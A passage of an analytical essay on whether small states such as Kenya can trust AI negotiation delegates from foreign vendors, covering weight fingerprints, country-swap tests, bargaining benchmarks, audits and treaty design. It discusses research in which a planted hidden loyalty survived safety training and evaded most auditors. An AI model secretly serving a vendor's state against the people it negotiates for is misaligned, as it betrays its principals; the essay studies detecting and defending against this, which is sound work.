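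Everyone who uses an open-weight model downloads the same published file, so a vendor that wanted to harm Kenya would have to put the bias where researchers in every country could look for it. With a closed model, the vendor could make a special copy for Kenya. Kenya could reduce this risk by insisting on the version other customers use and checking that its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if any weight changes, matches theirs. The best customer to compare with would be one that the vendor's state would not want to harm, such as an American bank. Getting a closed model's weights at all is the harder problem, because a trade ministry is a much smaller customer than the Pentagon and may find that no leading vendor will hand them over.

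Training a model from scratch is very expensive, so a small country might make its "home-built" delegate by adapting somebody else's open weights. Adapting the weights does not necessarily remove a bias already in them. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which hidden behaviour survived training meant to make the model safe.

Using a third-country vendor changes which government has legal power over the delegate, and so whether the government with that power has a motive to use it, but it does not block any form of tilt. It helps if the third country has no stake in the talks and would refuse a request from a state that does. Crypto AG's customers wrongly relied on Swiss neutrality for this protection. A ministry would also need to know whose model the vendor's product is built on and whose cloud it runs in. Using several vendors helps only to the extent that they answer to different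 governments and their models were not trained on the same material.

The parties could all agree on one model, inspect it together, and each run their own copy with private instructions. A bias in favour of one party would then have to get past experts working for the others, though some parties may have much better experts than others. Each party could also rehearse against a copy of another's delegate thousands of times before the talks, which would help those with more computing power.

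A shared delegate can favour one side even if no one has tampered with it. When Liang and Xu had each model bargain against a copy of itself, the buyer got 91.4 per cent of the surplus with Alibaba's flagship model and 37.9 per cent with OpenAI's. Parties that adopted a common model would need to check how it behaved in every bargaining role.

Using AI only for analysis, while people set the limits and make the offers, suits the strengths that researchers have found so far. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents could usually state what the other side wanted but did not reliably use that knowledge over several rounds of bargaining. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), older models largely ignored whether their alternatives to a deal were good or bad. Sellers with weak alternatives still opened with extreme demands, and models conceded more when they were in the stronger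 position.

Even when officials make the offers themselves, they may take their numbers from the delegate. When Ríos and colleagues had models bargain against copies of themselves, opening offers correlated strongly with final prices, at about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If human talks work even partly like this, a skewed delegate that suggests the first offer has done most of its damage before talks begin. A ministry would be better protected if its officials wrote down their limits and opening offer before consulting the delegate, and then required it to justify any change. This takes people who know the subject, and small states turn to delegates partly because they have few such people.

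Every option still depends on chips, most of them American designs whose export Washington can block. This dependence matters much more for training a model than for running one. A single delegation might need only a few servers, which would keep working if the United States stopped further sales. A country that trains its own models needs thousands of chips and regular replacements. The home-built option therefore gives the chip supplier's government the most leverage over later versions, even though it looks the most independent.

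### What a buyer can test

Anyone choosing a delegate can first test it on both sides of a negotiation. In Liang and Xu's trials, Google's flagship model got 54.3 per cent of the surplus when it bought from OpenAI's, while OpenAI's got 43.0 per cent when it bought from Google's. Google's model therefore did better in both roles, which a test in only one would not have shown.

Kenya could run a simplified version of its coming talks in this way, with the candidate delegate playing Kenya and then the United States against a model that Kenya trusts more, and then repeat the exercise with invented country names. A delegate that bargains well for everyone except Kenya deserves suspicion. Comparing the delegate with itself matters because honest models also differ from one another. Changing which company's flagship model played the seller moved the division by 7 to 18 percentage points of the surplus,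 or roughly 3 to 7 units out of 40. A skew of 10 units might stand out from differences of that size, but a skew of 3 would not.

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, show how to swap country names carefully. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country commits a crime or other violation against another, and gave each model two versions that differed only in which country was the aggressor. Another AI model scored the unevenness of each pair of answers from 0 to 15. All seven open-weight models treated rivals such as Russia and Ukraine less evenly than fictional countries or countries without a recent conflict, by 0.50 to 2.11 points.

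Their most useful result for a ministry is that the answers differed a good deal even when they reworded only the opening sentence and kept the same countries. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points for the rival pairs. A tester who changed the names once and accused the vendor because the advice differed would therefore often be wrong. Kenya would need many runs with the real names, many with invented names, and many with the real names and slightly different wording.

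Changing the names has two other weaknesses. An honest adviser might recommend different terms against the United States than against an invented country, because the United States has a known history of walking away from some kinds of deal and accepting others. Also, the facts of the dispute, rather than the names, could trigger the skew, so the delegate would give the same bad advice in both versions and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

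Comparing the delegate's beliefs with what countries have done avoids the first weakness. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) had four models vote as each permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 failed draft resolutions, then compared their votes with the real ones. Across this test and four others, the models tended to place China and Russia further towards opposition than the chosen baselines did, and the United States, Britain and France further towards support.

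One of those tests is less convincing. The model is told that a veto blocked a resolution that the council had adopted, and repeatedly naming the same country is treated as a sign of bias. The models mostly named Russia, which is a sensible guess because Russia has used its veto more often than any other member.

Kenya could adapt the voting test by asking its delegate to predict how American negotiators answered past Kenyan offers, using records from its archives that no vendor could have trained on. A delegate that consistently expected more resistance than the Americans had shown would push Kenya to accept too little. Kenya should run the test only on a locally run model, or it would leak the archives. The test would also be less informative about a bargain unlike any before it.

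Outside auditors look for a hidden aim directly, but recent results are discouraging. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the auditors mostly missed the planted loyalty. They could also have accused an innocent model, because when they knew exactly what to look for, the smallest untampered model gave loyal-looking answers more often than its tampered copy did.

Auditors with more access may do better. Lamerton and Roger describe an earlier experiment in which researchers who could examine a model's internal workings uncovered its hidden aims, while asking the model never worked. Checking the training data also helped in their own study. A ministry that holds the weights can at least allow an internal examination, which the customer of a hosted model cannot. Any test is also much more useful if nobody can change the tested copy afterwards.

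None of these methods can certify that a delegate is honest, but they are better at ruling out large, crude skews. The buyer should lower its estimate of *p* only a little after a clean result, though that may be enough for a fishing quota.

### When the deal is permanent

A tilt does more harm when nobody can correct it. Suppose the 100 units arrive evenly over a hundred years, so a 15-unit tilt loses the buyer 0.15 units a year. If the parties review the deal after 20 years, with an even chance of exposing the tilt and restoring fair terms, the expected loss falls to 9 units: 3 before the review and 6 after it. Assuming the home-built delegate's deal would stay the same, the break-even chance rises from one third to five ninths. A buyer can therefore accept more risk from a foreign delegate if the treaty contains a review clause.

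A clause that lets a cheated party reopen the deal may let a stronger party do so too. In a bargain over shared futures, for example, one bloc might give up its claim to distant resources in return for the other's promise to leave Earth and the nearby planets alone. Twenty years later the second bloc may be far richer and better armed, and could use the clause to escape its promise. The first bloc might sensibly prefer a slightly unfair deal that binds everyone to a fair one that the second bloc can rewrite. Reopening the deal would also mean another negotiation, with another chance to tilt a delegate.

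A narrower clause could allow a review only on proof of tampering. That would keep the deal more binding, but such proof is rare. The parties could instead divide 80 per cent of the resources now and leave the rest for their successors, who could use it to repair mistakes without taking back what anyone already holds. This works only for mistakes smaller than the reserve, and the parties would still have to agree on who had been harmed.

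Staged commitments reduce the temptation to cheat. Axelrod pointed out that the drafters of a treaty can sometimes keep the stakes of each stage roughly equal, so that no single stage offers enough gain to justify a surprise defection. Suppose again that a government would lose 200 units if caught skewing a delegate and has a one-in-four chance of being caught. Its expected loss is 50, so it would skew a single bargain to gain 1,000. If the parties negotiate the same bargain in 25 equal stages, skewing one stage gains only 40. The government then loses 10 on average each time it tries, and it gets no more chances once it is caught.

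The calculation depends on the buyer having a fresh chance to catch the skew at every stage. A skew that stayed hidden until the last signature would still be worth the full 1,000 units, and no number of stages would deter one that nobody could detect. Some decisions also can't be split into stages. For example, whoever first settles a distant region may gain a lead that later stages cannot undo. And a party that has already received what it wanted may abandon the remaining stages.

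Starting small may help more with choosing a delegate than with drafting the treaty. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models someone who repeatedly passes information to a party that privately knows whether their interests conflict. A ministry briefing a foreign delegate is in roughly the same position. When the potential conflict is large, the stakes in the model rise over time, and a ministry could likewise give a new delegate minor disputes first. But a patient government could wait for the largest dispute before tilting the delegate, so the ministry should not hand over that dispute unchecked just because the delegate behaved well in the smaller ones.

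Inspecting delegates before signing matters more in these bargains because there may be no useful remedy afterwards. Treaty law's remedies are weak even where states have agreed to use them, and there may be no court with authority over the parties to a division of resources in space. A cheated party's main recourse would be to stop keeping its side of the deal. An honest counterpart has a reason to prevent that, and so to want the other side's delegate to be free of tampering. Joint inspection is therefore more realistic for a permanent treaty than for a tariff schedule, where few governments would bother. A counterpart strong enough to hold the other side to the deal by force would have much less reason to cooperate.

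Some of those with the most at stake would be non-state groups, such as a religious community or an Indigenous people living across several countries. Such a group may hold values that no government in the talks shares. It couldn't train its own model and would have no intelligence service to test someone else's. Its own government might be its main opponent in the talks and also have jurisdiction over the vendor. The group could run an open-weight model on its own machines and share the cost of an audit with similar groups. States that wanted its lasting agreement could also give it a right to inspect every delegate in the negotiation.

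Without such help, the group's only alternative to the foreign delegate might be a few overworked human advisers who would bring it 48 units. It would then lose 12 units by refusing the delegate, and the break-even chance would be 12 divided by 15, or 80 per cent, so it could rationally use a delegate that it thought was probably tilted.
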